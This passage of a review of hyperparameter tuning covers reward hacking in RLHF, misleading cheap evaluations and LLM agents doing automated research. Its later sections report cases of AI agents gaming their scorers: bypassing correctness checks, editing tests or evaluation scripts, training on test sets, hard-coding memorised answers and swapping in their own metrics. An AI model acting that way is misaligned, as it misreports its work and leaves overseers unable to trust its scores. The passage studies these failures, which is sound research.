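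Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022 linked strong selection on reward-model scores to lower true quality. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when a reward model or another language model does the scoring.

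The best regularisation strength varies between models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a search over six values of β from 0 to 0.2, which selected 0.01 for one small model and 0.1 for another. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the researchers used a detector of statistically unusual answers to help choose two other regularisation strengths. The detector showed signs of hacking when either strength was too low, and almost none once it reached 0.1. That value also gave the best results when GPT-4 compared the answers. Both studies used language-model systems as judges, so neither measured quality directly.

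*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports experiments in which models earned points within systems of rules that contained loopholes. A KL penalty made only a marginal difference, as did encouraging more varied answers or periodically resetting the weights that training had added. The models kept finding loopholes as long as some reward was available within the rules.

The penalty doesn't reduce hacks relative to correct answers when the checker gives both the same reward. Suppose the checker gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and the original model's answers are 20% correct, 2% accepted hacks and 78% rejected. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.3, about 81% of answers are correct and 8% are hacks. With β = 0.1, the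 figures are about 91% and 9%. In both cases the ratio of correct answers to hacks is ten to one, the same as in the original model.

Without the penalty, any mixture of accepted answers earns full reward, so the details of training determine the mixture, which may contain more or fewer hacks than the original. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which training had been reducing hacks. Raising the penalty's strength, β, to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong penalty therefore helps when training would otherwise increase the share of hacks, but does harm when training would reduce it.

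Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising large gradients instead. The gradient measures how sharply the reward changes as the weights change, and they argue that hacks often occur at narrow peaks of the reward. In one experiment, a small model learned school mathematics with another small model as judge. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising it prevented the collapse. The method did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, but their theory doesn't rule out a broad region of wrong answers with high rewards. The method also adds a hyperparameter to tune, the strength of the penalty.

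### Training length, batch size and learning rate

Choosing when to stop training is itself a tuning problem, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives direct evidence of what happens when that choice is based on the training reward. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a weak language model to check their answers against lists of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers. At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak checker had newly credited. By the end of training, the rejection rate had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

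The highest training reward always came at the end of training, while the panel's reward peaked earlier, at step 250 for the smallest model, 200 for the middle one and 400 for the largest. Selecting by training reward therefore picked a worse checkpoint for each model, but lost only 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's reward, which is small given how much the false credit had grown.

Longer training doesn't always increase hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), doubling the training on an easy set of coding problems from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) links the effect of training time to the model's initial mix of correct answers and hacks. With one mix, the share of answers the checker accepted rose throughout training while the share that were correct fell. With another,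 both shares rose throughout the recorded training. A stopping rule that is safe for one model can therefore be harmful for another.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the widest comparison of settings. It covers 325 training runs on programming problems, in environments with deliberate loopholes, across 33 combinations of model size, learning rate, prompt order and number of answers per prompt. For each run, it reports the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

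All four settings affected the onset of hacking. Sampling more answers per prompt, which enlarges the batch used for each update, made the onset earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also made hacking worse. The original model's hacking rate was a poor predictor of the onset, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach it.

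A tuner that compared these combinations by reward after a fixed number of steps could favour those in which hacking starts early. Suppose that after 100 steps one combination produces 45% correct answers and 5% hacks, while another produces 20% correct answers and 70% hacks. If every correct answer and every hack earns one point, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, and the tuner picks the second. Deng and colleagues did not run this comparison.

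They did search for training settings that delay reward hacking. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a larger one under new settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs, which vary a lot by chance. They then used the simulator to look for prompt orders with a late onset, and found orders that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over. This automated search delayed hacking because it scored settings by predicted onset instead of reward. But the onset counts only hacks that the detector recognises, so a prompt order that encouraged an unfamiliar hack could also look safe.

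## What happens when settings are judged by a cheaper test?

Full training runs often take too much computing to repeat for every setting. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021), training one image classifier took about four days on one core of a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, and an experiment with 50 classifiers took 200 core-days. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that developers of the largest language models can usually do only one training run at full size. Tuners therefore use low-fidelity evaluation, such as a shorter run, a smaller model or a weaker test.

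The score of a setting θ on a cheap test differs from its score on the full test in two ways:

cheap score = full score + b(θ) + noise.

The noise changes from run to run, so averaging several runs reduces it. The bias b(θ) is the consistent difference between the two tests' results for setting θ, so averaging doesn't reduce it. A bias that is the same for every setting is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

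Suppose setting A reaches 60% accuracy after a tenth of its training and 90% after all of it, while setting B reaches 70% and then 85%. If chance moves each short result by about five points, one short run of each puts B ahead 92% of the time. Averaging 25 short runs of each puts B ahead almost every time, so repetition makes the wrong choice more likely. A tuner that returns B has exploited a systematic flaw in its score. Short runs on new data would also put B ahead, and only full runs of both settings would reveal the mistake.

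### Short training runs

The learning rate is easy to misjudge from a short run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, using a simple model called a noisy quadratic. In this model, the loss, which training tries to reduce, forms a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Each update relies on a small batch of examples, so its estimate of the lowest point is off by a random amount.

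Let h be the curvature in one direction (how steep the valley is), α the learning rate, and e the average loss above the minimum in that direction. With plain gradient descent, and with Wu and colleagues' assumption that noise variance is inversely proportional to curvature, one update changes e to

(1 − αh)² × e + α²h²/2.

The first term is what remains of the old loss, and the second is new loss from noise. For example, suppose a steep direction has h = 1 and e = 0.5, and a flat one has h = 0.01 and e = 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first update leaves the loss in the steep direction at 0.5, because noise adds back as much as the update removes, and lowers the loss in the flat one to 0.98. With a rate of 0.1, the loss in the steep direction falls to 0.41 and the loss in the flat one barely changes. The table continues the calculation.

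| Updates | Loss with rate 0.1 throughout | Loss with rate 1, cut to 0.1 after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

A tuner that tests each learning rate for 10 updates picks 0.1, which converges quickly along the steep direction but very slowly along the flat one. The higher rate first covers the distance along the flat direction, and lowering it late in training then removes the noise along the steep one. These losses are already averaged over the noise, so repeating the 10-update tests would not change the ranking.

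Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions, 250 updates and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. A schedule optimised for the final loss ended at a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed values and 63.86 for a greedy schedule, which minimised the loss after the next update. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for gradient descent without momentum, greedy choices are optimal when curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The bias therefore needs both noise and uneven curvature, which most neural-network training has.

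Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that recognised handwritten digits. After 20,000 updates, the schedule tuned on 100-update runs had a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned on full-length runs. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network using the short-run schedule was still badly undertrained. They also warn against relying on a weak tuner to avoid the problem, because it may get stuck on settings that happen to work well, and a better tuner would then give worse results.

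Tuning on short runs can also make the learning rate too high for longer runs, rather than too low. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* compared runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 updates and found that longer runs needed a lower peak learning rate. The two results are compatible if the short runs in the later study lowered the rate at the end, since a high peak then does less short-term harm. The study corrects for run length with a cube-root rule, which is possible because the bias is predictable.

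### Early elimination

Successive halving and Hyperband rely on short runs ranking settings in roughly the same order as long runs. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested this condition on a database of learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training. When the candidate algorithms' curves rarely crossed, successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm. It did so less often when the curves crossed frequently, and the problem was worst when early results decided most of the eliminations.

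A tuner could instead predict how each curve will continue. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on neural networks that predict clicks. The results were competitive, but the predictor needed complete learning curves as training data, and ordinary successive halving made better use of the extra computing time. Reusing curves from earlier projects could reduce the computing time needed.

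Zhang and colleagues, whose tuned Half Cheetah learned to cartwheel, also measured how well short runs predicted long ones. They trained agents on four simulated tasks, using Hyperband to tune the planner and the neural networks separately. The table gives the rank correlation between scores at three run lengths, which were 8, 26 and 80 trials for Pusher and 33, 100 and 300 for the others. A negative value means the order of the settings tended to reverse. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the rankings were unrelated.

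| Task and tuned part | Short and medium (18 settings) | Short and long (6 settings) | Medium and long (11 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, planner | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.87) | 0.76 (0.006) |
| Hopper, planner | 0.67 (0.002) | −0.66 (0.16) | −0.26 (0.43) |
| Half Cheetah, planner | −0.17 (0.50) | 0.54 (0.27) | 0.58 (0.06) |
| Daisy, planner | 0.20 (0.42) | −0.66 (0.16) | 0.26 (0.43) |
| Pusher, networks | 0.24 (0.34) | −0.14 (0.79) | 0.16 (0.63) |
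| Hopper, networks | 0.70 (0.001) | 0.77 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.21) |
| Half Cheetah, networks | 0.70 (0.001) | 0.12 (0.83) | 0.75 (0.008) |
| Daisy, networks | 0.57 (0.014) | −0.37 (0.47) | 0.25 (0.47) |

Zhang and colleagues have too little data to establish their conclusion that different settings suit different training lengths. Six of the 24 correlations are negative, but none of those is statistically significant, and the six that are significant are all positive. With only six settings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, and none of the correlations between short and long runs does.

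Hyperband's eliminations probably also lowered the correlations, since most settings in the long runs had already done well in shorter ones, much as in the Lingeling comparison. The settings it dropped never had a long run, so the data can't show how many of them would have won.

### Greedy copying in population-based training

Population-based training makes many short-term comparisons within one long run. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's experiment, 50 image classifiers trained in parallel on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every 2,400 updates, the worst quarter copied the weights and learning rates of the best quarter. Lowering the learning rate immediately raises accuracy, so classifiers with low rates kept winning these comparisons, and the whole population cut its rate far too early.

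Dalibard and Jaderberg then trained new classifiers with the schedules the search had found. Test accuracy averaged 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a random search that only scaled a schedule people had already tuned. That comparison favours random search, because the human schedule already kept the rate high for a long time. But population-based training also had lower validation accuracy, 75.8% against 80.5%, so it did worse even on the measure it was optimising. This failure was visible in the final score, unlike the false speed record in the Glucose case.

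Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that the damage depends on the length of the run. They trained populations of 32 agents on five simulated movement tasks. After 50 million steps, population-based training matched or beat random search on most tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five. Between those two points, its score on a walking task called Walker2D rose only from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search's score rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

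Besides lowering learning rates too early, population-based training makes the agents more alike through repeated copying, so the population can get stuck on one mediocre solution. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the hyperparameters and let agents copy only weights, population-based training still did worse than independent agents on some tasks.

To fix this, they split the population into four groups that compared agents every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. If an agent from a slower group overtook one from a faster group, the faster group could copy both its weights and its hyperparameters. Slower groups could copy only weights from faster ones, which protected them from learning rates chosen for quick gains. This version scored 9,545 on Walker2D. Dalibard and Jaderberg had instead scored some classifiers by how quickly they improved, which raised test accuracy to 76.5%, but rate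 of improvement is itself a proxy for final performance.

Greedy selection can still work well. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* reported that its method raised one agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D tasks. Lowering the learning rate during training is often right, but doing it too soon is harmful.

### Architecture search with shared weights

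Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's internal connections and operations. Training every candidate separately would take a great deal of computation, so DARTS, a method from 2019, trains one search network that contains all the options. Each connection in it computes a weighted mixture of the candidate operations. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights on training data and adjusting the mixture weights on validation data. It then keeps only the operations with the largest mixture weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search takes about as much computation as training a single network.

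The test that takes less compute here is the validation performance of the search network, and the full test is the performance of the smaller network after separate training. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, compared the two on four search spaces and three image datasets. Validation error kept falling during the search, but after a point the chosen networks got worse on test data. In three of the search spaces, the chosen networks consisted mostly of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no trainable weights.

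The fourth search space offered only two choices for each operation: either a convolution (a standard image-processing operation) or random noise in place of the input. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations. These networks had an average test error of 6.95% over three runs, compared with 4.17% when Zela and colleagues stopped the search early. In another case, early stopping cut the error from 9.88% to 2.80%, although the error without early stopping varied a lot between runs.

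The final deletion step explains part of the failure. If the search settles on a mixture of 55% skip connection and 45% convolution, the search network uses both, but the final network loses the convolution. This does little harm if the validation loss is flat around the chosen mixture, because nearby mixtures perform about as well, but it can do a lot of harm if the loss rises sharply. Zela and colleagues measured this sharpness for 24 networks in one search space and found that it had a correlation of 0.87 with test error. In their experiments, deleting the weaker operations never reduced the accuracy of flat solutions by much.

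Sharpness alone doesn't explain why the search favors skip connections. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) looks for the cause in how the search network converges. A skip connection is useful from the first update, while a convolution must first learn its weights, so a mixture adjusted during training may shift toward the skip connection early. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports that test error rose with the share of skip connections, and that removing them from the search made the results more stable. A larger search network isn't necessarily a more faithful test. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), DARTS chose skip connections for as many as all 16 operations when the search network was deeper.

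Zela and colleagues also compared DARTS with a random search that used shared weights. The random search found a network with lower test error in nine of the 12 combinations of search space and dataset, losing only where noise was an option. So optimising the quicker score more thoroughly often gave a worse network.

The search score can be misleading, as Zela and colleagues found in an experiment on estimating depth from pairs of images. They altered the images, a common way to prevent overfitting, and repeated the search at increasing strengths of alteration. Moderate alteration gave the best search score, an error of 3.28, and a final network with a test error of 3.37. The strongest alteration gave the worst search score, 7.45, but the best final network, with a test error of 2.33. A tuner that chose the strength by search score would have picked the moderate level.

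DARTS doesn't fail everywhere. On the original CIFAR-10 search space, which its developers had designed it for, the standard version had a test error of 2.91%, about the same as the 2.95% of Zela and colleagues' more heavily regularised version. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the standard version was clearly worse, with an error of 20.58% against 18.01%.

### Robustness measured with a weak attack

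An image classifier can make mistakes after changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. Researchers measure robustness to such changes by running an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, and recording how often the classifier is still right. True robustness is the classifier's accuracy under the worst allowed change to each image. A weak attack misses many harmful changes, so it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Running the same attack on more images doesn't correct this overestimate.

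Many attacks use the gradient to find the pixel changes that would most increase the error. A defence can defeat these attacks by making the gradient useless, even though the harmful changes still exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested five published defences with stronger attacks. One of these attacks needs no gradient, because it makes small random changes and measures their effect on the classifier's output.

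| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in original type of test | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves images closer to typical ones) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | About 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Below 1% |
| Learned removal of harmful changes | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

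On CIFAR-10, a tuner using the original tests would have chosen PixelDefend over adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images and was the only defence to withstand stronger attacks. The results show that a weak attack can reverse a ranking, but they don't show that an automated tuner has made this choice, because people designed these defences. Some of the defences did protect against attackers with no access to the model. The learned filter, for example, had won a competition against more than 100 such attacks.

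Training can exploit a weak attack even when nobody intends it to. Uesato and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that training against a simple one-step attack made the gradient misleading, unless the attack began from a random change to the image. The network's weights had adapted to the weakness of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be ineffective, and attributes this largely to the difficulty of evaluating them.

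### From small models to large ones

Developers often choose a large model's settings by testing them on a smaller proxy model. The best learning rate normally changes with a model's width, the number of units in each layer. A method called μP rescales the settings to compensate. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes a version in which a model four times as wide as the proxy uses a quarter of the proxy's learning rate in the hidden layers and starts with weights half as large.

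*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* found that μP carried the peak learning rate across widths, though the best peak still depended on training length. The usual explanation for this success may be incomplete. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, keeps training comparable across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research that found μP's benefit mainly early in training. A learning rate transferred without adjusting weight decay could therefore fail later in a long run.

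*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) identifies another mismatch, which is that the theory assumes a very wide model and relatively few updates, whereas real training uses many updates relative to the model's width. The paper also found that training can become unstable when the learning rate is too low in the embedding layer, which turns words or word fragments into numbers.

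Changing the data as well as the width is riskier. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* used μP to carry settings to a new image dataset, and the resulting model fitted even its training data less well than the alternatives. μP's developers had tuned the proxy on the same data as the large model and warned that settings might not carry over to other datasets, so this result doesn't contradict their original claim.

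Teams also use proxies to choose training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in data generally affected small and large models similarly, even when the large model used 175 times as much compute. The effects no longer matched in some cases where the proxy was much smaller still.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) shows that even a minor change to a small proxy model's hyperparameters can reverse which data mixture looks better. Teams often train every proxy with identical hyperparameters to make the comparison fair. But each mixture has its own best learning rate, and developers tune that rate before the full-size run. An automated search over mixtures would therefore tend to select data that suits the proxy's learning rate.

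Training the small proxy models with a lower learning rate largely fixed this. Across 23 data mixtures, their results correlated strongly with those of large models that were each fully tuned. A search over thousands of mixtures would be a harder test, because it has to choose among mixtures that perform similarly.

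## What changes when a language model does the tuning?

A classical tuner picks values from a search space that an engineer defined. A language-model agent, which runs commands and edits files in a loop, can rewrite the program it is tuning. It can also change the random seed, time limit, data split or scoring code if these are in files it can edit.

The best-known example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent gets a training script of about 630 lines, a scoring file it must not change, and written instructions. It edits the script, trains a small language model, keeps the edit if the score improves, and repeats this hundreds of times with nobody watching. ParamILS followed much the same routine in 2009. Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Karpathy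 of rediscovering automated machine learning. He replied that older methods such as neural architecture search were much less powerful.

### Ordinary tuning, luck and interference in one script

Suppose an engineer wants a lower error from this script, which trains a review classifier for five minutes.

```python
SEED = 42
LEARNING_RATE = 0.01
TIME_LIMIT = 300   # seconds

train_set, validation_set = split(reviews)
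model = new_model(SEED)
while seconds_elapsed() < TIME_LIMIT:
    model.update(next_batch(train_set), LEARNING_RATE)

print(error_rate(model, validation_set))
```

A classical tuner told to try learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 can change only the learning rate. A language model agent with permission to edit the file that sets the learning rate can change anything in that file.

| Edit | Why the printed error falls | Kind of edit |
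|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate to 0.003 | The model learns better | Ordinary tuning |
| Use a model that takes word order into account | The model learns better | Ordinary tuning, but outside the declared search space |
| Change the seed to 137 | The new starting weights were lucky | Fitting noise, and overtuning if the new model does worse on new reviews |
| Raise the time limit to 600 seconds | The model trains for longer | Score exploitation, if the goal was the best model in five minutes |
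| Add the validation reviews to the training set | The model has already seen the answers | Measurement interference |
| Print the error on short reviews only | The hard cases no longer count | Measurement interference |

Whether the seed change matters depends on whether the engineer wants to keep the trained model or reuse the recipe. Suppose the validation error varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 20 seeds will then look about 0.56 points better than average. Some of that improvement may be real for the trained model, because some starting weights do lead to better models. But the recipe is no better, so the improvement won't carry over if the engineer uses it to train a larger model.

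Scoring the model on new reviews with a separate program would expose both cases of measurement interference, but not the longer time limit, because the model really is better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) draws a related distinction between general hacks, such as editing the grader, which would work on almost any task, and task-specific hacks, which exploit how one task measures success. A reviewer can recognise a task-specific hack only by knowing what honest progress on that task looks like. Doubling the time limit is closer to a task-specific hack, since the reviewer has to know that the five-minute limit was a condition.

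### Language models against classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine tuners on the autoresearch task. Each had 24 hours of GPU time and three repetitions to improve a language model of about 50 million parameters, with five minutes of training per trial. The fixed search space consisted of 14 hyperparameters that a program extracted from the training script, and it did not include the seed, the time limit or the choice of data. One agent could instead rewrite the whole training script, though it was instructed to treat a separate preparation file as read-only.

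The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Tuner | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training script | 0.9770 |
| SMAC | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9778 |
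| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Training script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |

TPE builds a model of which values tend to score well, and CMA-ES repeatedly samples settings around a moving centre. Both clearly beat the Qwen agent in the fixed space. The gap between TPE and the Opus agent that edited code is far too small to be meaningful, since TPE's results varied by about 0.002 between repetitions. Ferreira and colleagues did not test Opus alone in the fixed space, so a stronger model might do better there than Qwen.

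The Qwen agent did badly partly because it changed its settings too little between trials, with an average distance between consecutive settings about a seventh of TPE's. That makes for poor tuning, but a search that stays near the default is also less likely to reach a faulty setting far from it. The comparison can't show which tuner exploits its score more, because it ranks all of them by the validation score they were optimising.

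Giving an agent access to the code can improve its results. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that could change only hyperparameters and architecture and levelled off at 0.98 times the result of manual tuning. A single agent with access to the code reached 1.10 times the manual result. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to grant this access, even though it also makes interference possible.

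### Gains that don't carry over

A commenter on autoresearch noticed that the last improvement on Karpathy's published plot was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. This one edit doesn't show that the earlier gains were luck, but the loop kept it under the same rule as every other edit. *AutoScientists* (2026) calls the general problem "champion pollution", in which an agent system promotes a new best program because of noise.

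Changing the random seed can change a result about as much as the improvements people are looking for. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) had already tried several changes to a small language model. The best improved the result by 2% and another by only 0.3%, so he trained seven more models to see how much was chance. The initial weights affected the result quite a lot, while the other randomness in training had little effect. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard scanned up to 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and reported that it was surprisingly easy to find one that did much better than average.

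Research agents also lose performance when they choose their final model. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports experiments by Toledo and colleagues from 2025 on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle-style machine-learning competitions. The agents normally submitted the model with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead raised the share of competitions that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using the same validation set for the search and the final choice. The figure doesn't separate these two causes, and it overstates how much a better selection rule could recover, because picking the highest test score favors models that were lucky on the test set.

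The gap could in principle be much larger, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks why it stays small in ordinary machine-learning research. The paper looks at compression. A standard bound shows why that might help. If a recipe takes k bits to write down, there are at most 2^k such recipes. With 95% probability, none of them has a validation error more than

√((k × ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

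below its true error, where n is the number of validation cases. Fourteen hyperparameters with 128 possible values each take 98 bits. With 100,000 validation cases, the gap is then at most 1.9 percentage points, whatever order the agent tried the recipes in. With 1,000 cases the limit is 19 points, which is too loose to be much use.

An agent that edits code can also lengthen the program and use the extra code to store memorised answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues saw this happen on a task from a real product. The program had to identify which Quran verses appear in an automatic transcript of a recitation and divide the transcript between them. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, three times each for up to 30 experiments or an hour. The score was the sum of several kinds of error on 258 recordings, and an empty program scored 2.0.

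Codex's programs averaged 0.007 and Claude's 0.078. But Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, mostly as answers to particular recordings, while Claude's contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers would have, because two of the official answers were inconsistent with the labelling rules. A classical tuner adjusting the same program's numerical settings could not have hard-coded answers unless somebody had put a list of them in the search space.

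The team repeated the experiment with a held-out test set and told both agents about it. They also stopped showing the expected answers in failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorised answers disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex averaged 0.085 for detection and splitting errors, against 0.121 for Claude, so Codex had also written a good general program as well as memorising answers. The team made all these changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them stopped the memorising. Three runs per agent are also too few to say much about either product.

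### When the agent can get around the scorer

In early 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual PyTorch versions. An outside user then examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's correction that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and, in a number of cases, avoided the check altogether.

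In the Glucose case, nobody checked the solver's answers during tuning. Sakana AI had a check, but its search found programs that got past it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists other common patterns in kernels written by language models. Some call an existing library instead of implementing the computation, some contain a new kernel but never use it, and some compute nothing and still pass. A library call gives the right output, so a more thorough correctness test would still accept it.

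Similar behaviour occurs in many kinds of research task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes several cases in which models modified tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers that the scorer used to check their work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had ten hours on one GPU to train a language model for a particular benchmark. Some trained it on the test set, and some downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents severely gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 scientific tasks, including by computing scores on a favourable part of the test set and editing the evaluation script. Scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed data split, so some of these agents may have been filling a gap in the instructions rather than breaking a rule.

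An agent can find a weakness in the scorer with very little search. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, reports that strong models exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. A small search budget offers less protection than it does with a classical tuner, because an agent that can read the task and work out what the scorer will accept doesn't need to find a rare flaw by chance, as random search does.

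The program around the model matters too. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning results and found gaming with one agent framework but none with another. The frameworks differed in several ways, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

Cheating can change a measurement by a large factor. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent program, and the estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

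| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of the model's ability. It also thinks that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Prompts are settings too, and people increasingly tune them automatically. A tuner that compared prompts by raw success rate could therefore pick the one that produces the most cheating, although METR did not test this.

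### Can an agent report a broken score?

SMAC could not report that Glucose was giving wrong answers, because it received only runtimes. A language model can read the data and the code and report problems it notices. In the Quran experiments, both agents flagged the same label as probably wrong, and the team corrected it after the second study. This ability would be valuable in ordinary tuning, where faulty scores often go unnoticed for a long time.

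Claude Code also stopped after 12 or 13 experiments in each run of the first study, and its programs were shorter and more general than Codex's. None of this counted toward the score, though the instructions said to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. A classical tuner would have continued until its budget ran out and kept whatever scored best.

Other agents have been less helpful. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes an agent that never questioned its metric. The developers explained why each measure mattered, reported several measures instead of one, and checked the results between runs. These steps reduced the problem but did not solve it.

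A language model that can criticise a score can also use that ability to game it. *Automating ML for Science* describes one kind of gaming in which agents claimed that the official metric was incorrect or invented a non-standard evaluation. An engineer would want an agent to report a bad label to a person. But if the agent replaces the metric and then reports a higher score, the engineer can no longer compare that score with earlier ones, even if the complaint was justified.

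Agents can also do a lot of honest tuning. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports 1,197 trials on three training tasks, in which the agents wrote the code but a separate evaluator controlled the measurements. The agents improved the three starting recipes by 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) ran the original autoresearch program with five agents and saw no cheating. They still saw no clear cheating after adding pressure and setting targets the agents could not reach. They made only a few runs, but the result counts against the idea that an unsupervised agent will always game its score.

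### Blind results and described shortcuts

An agent may arrive at a flawed program blindly, as SMAC did with Glucose, by trying edits and keeping the ones that score well. In other cases, the model writes that it is going to take a shortcut and then takes it. People often call both "cheating", which makes published rates of cheating hard to interpret.

In their main experiment, Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task, many records came from the same user or device, and these sources appeared in both the training set and the public test set. A program could score well on the public test set by looking up each source's past results instead of learning the general pattern. The lookup was useless on a hidden test set, which contained only new sources.

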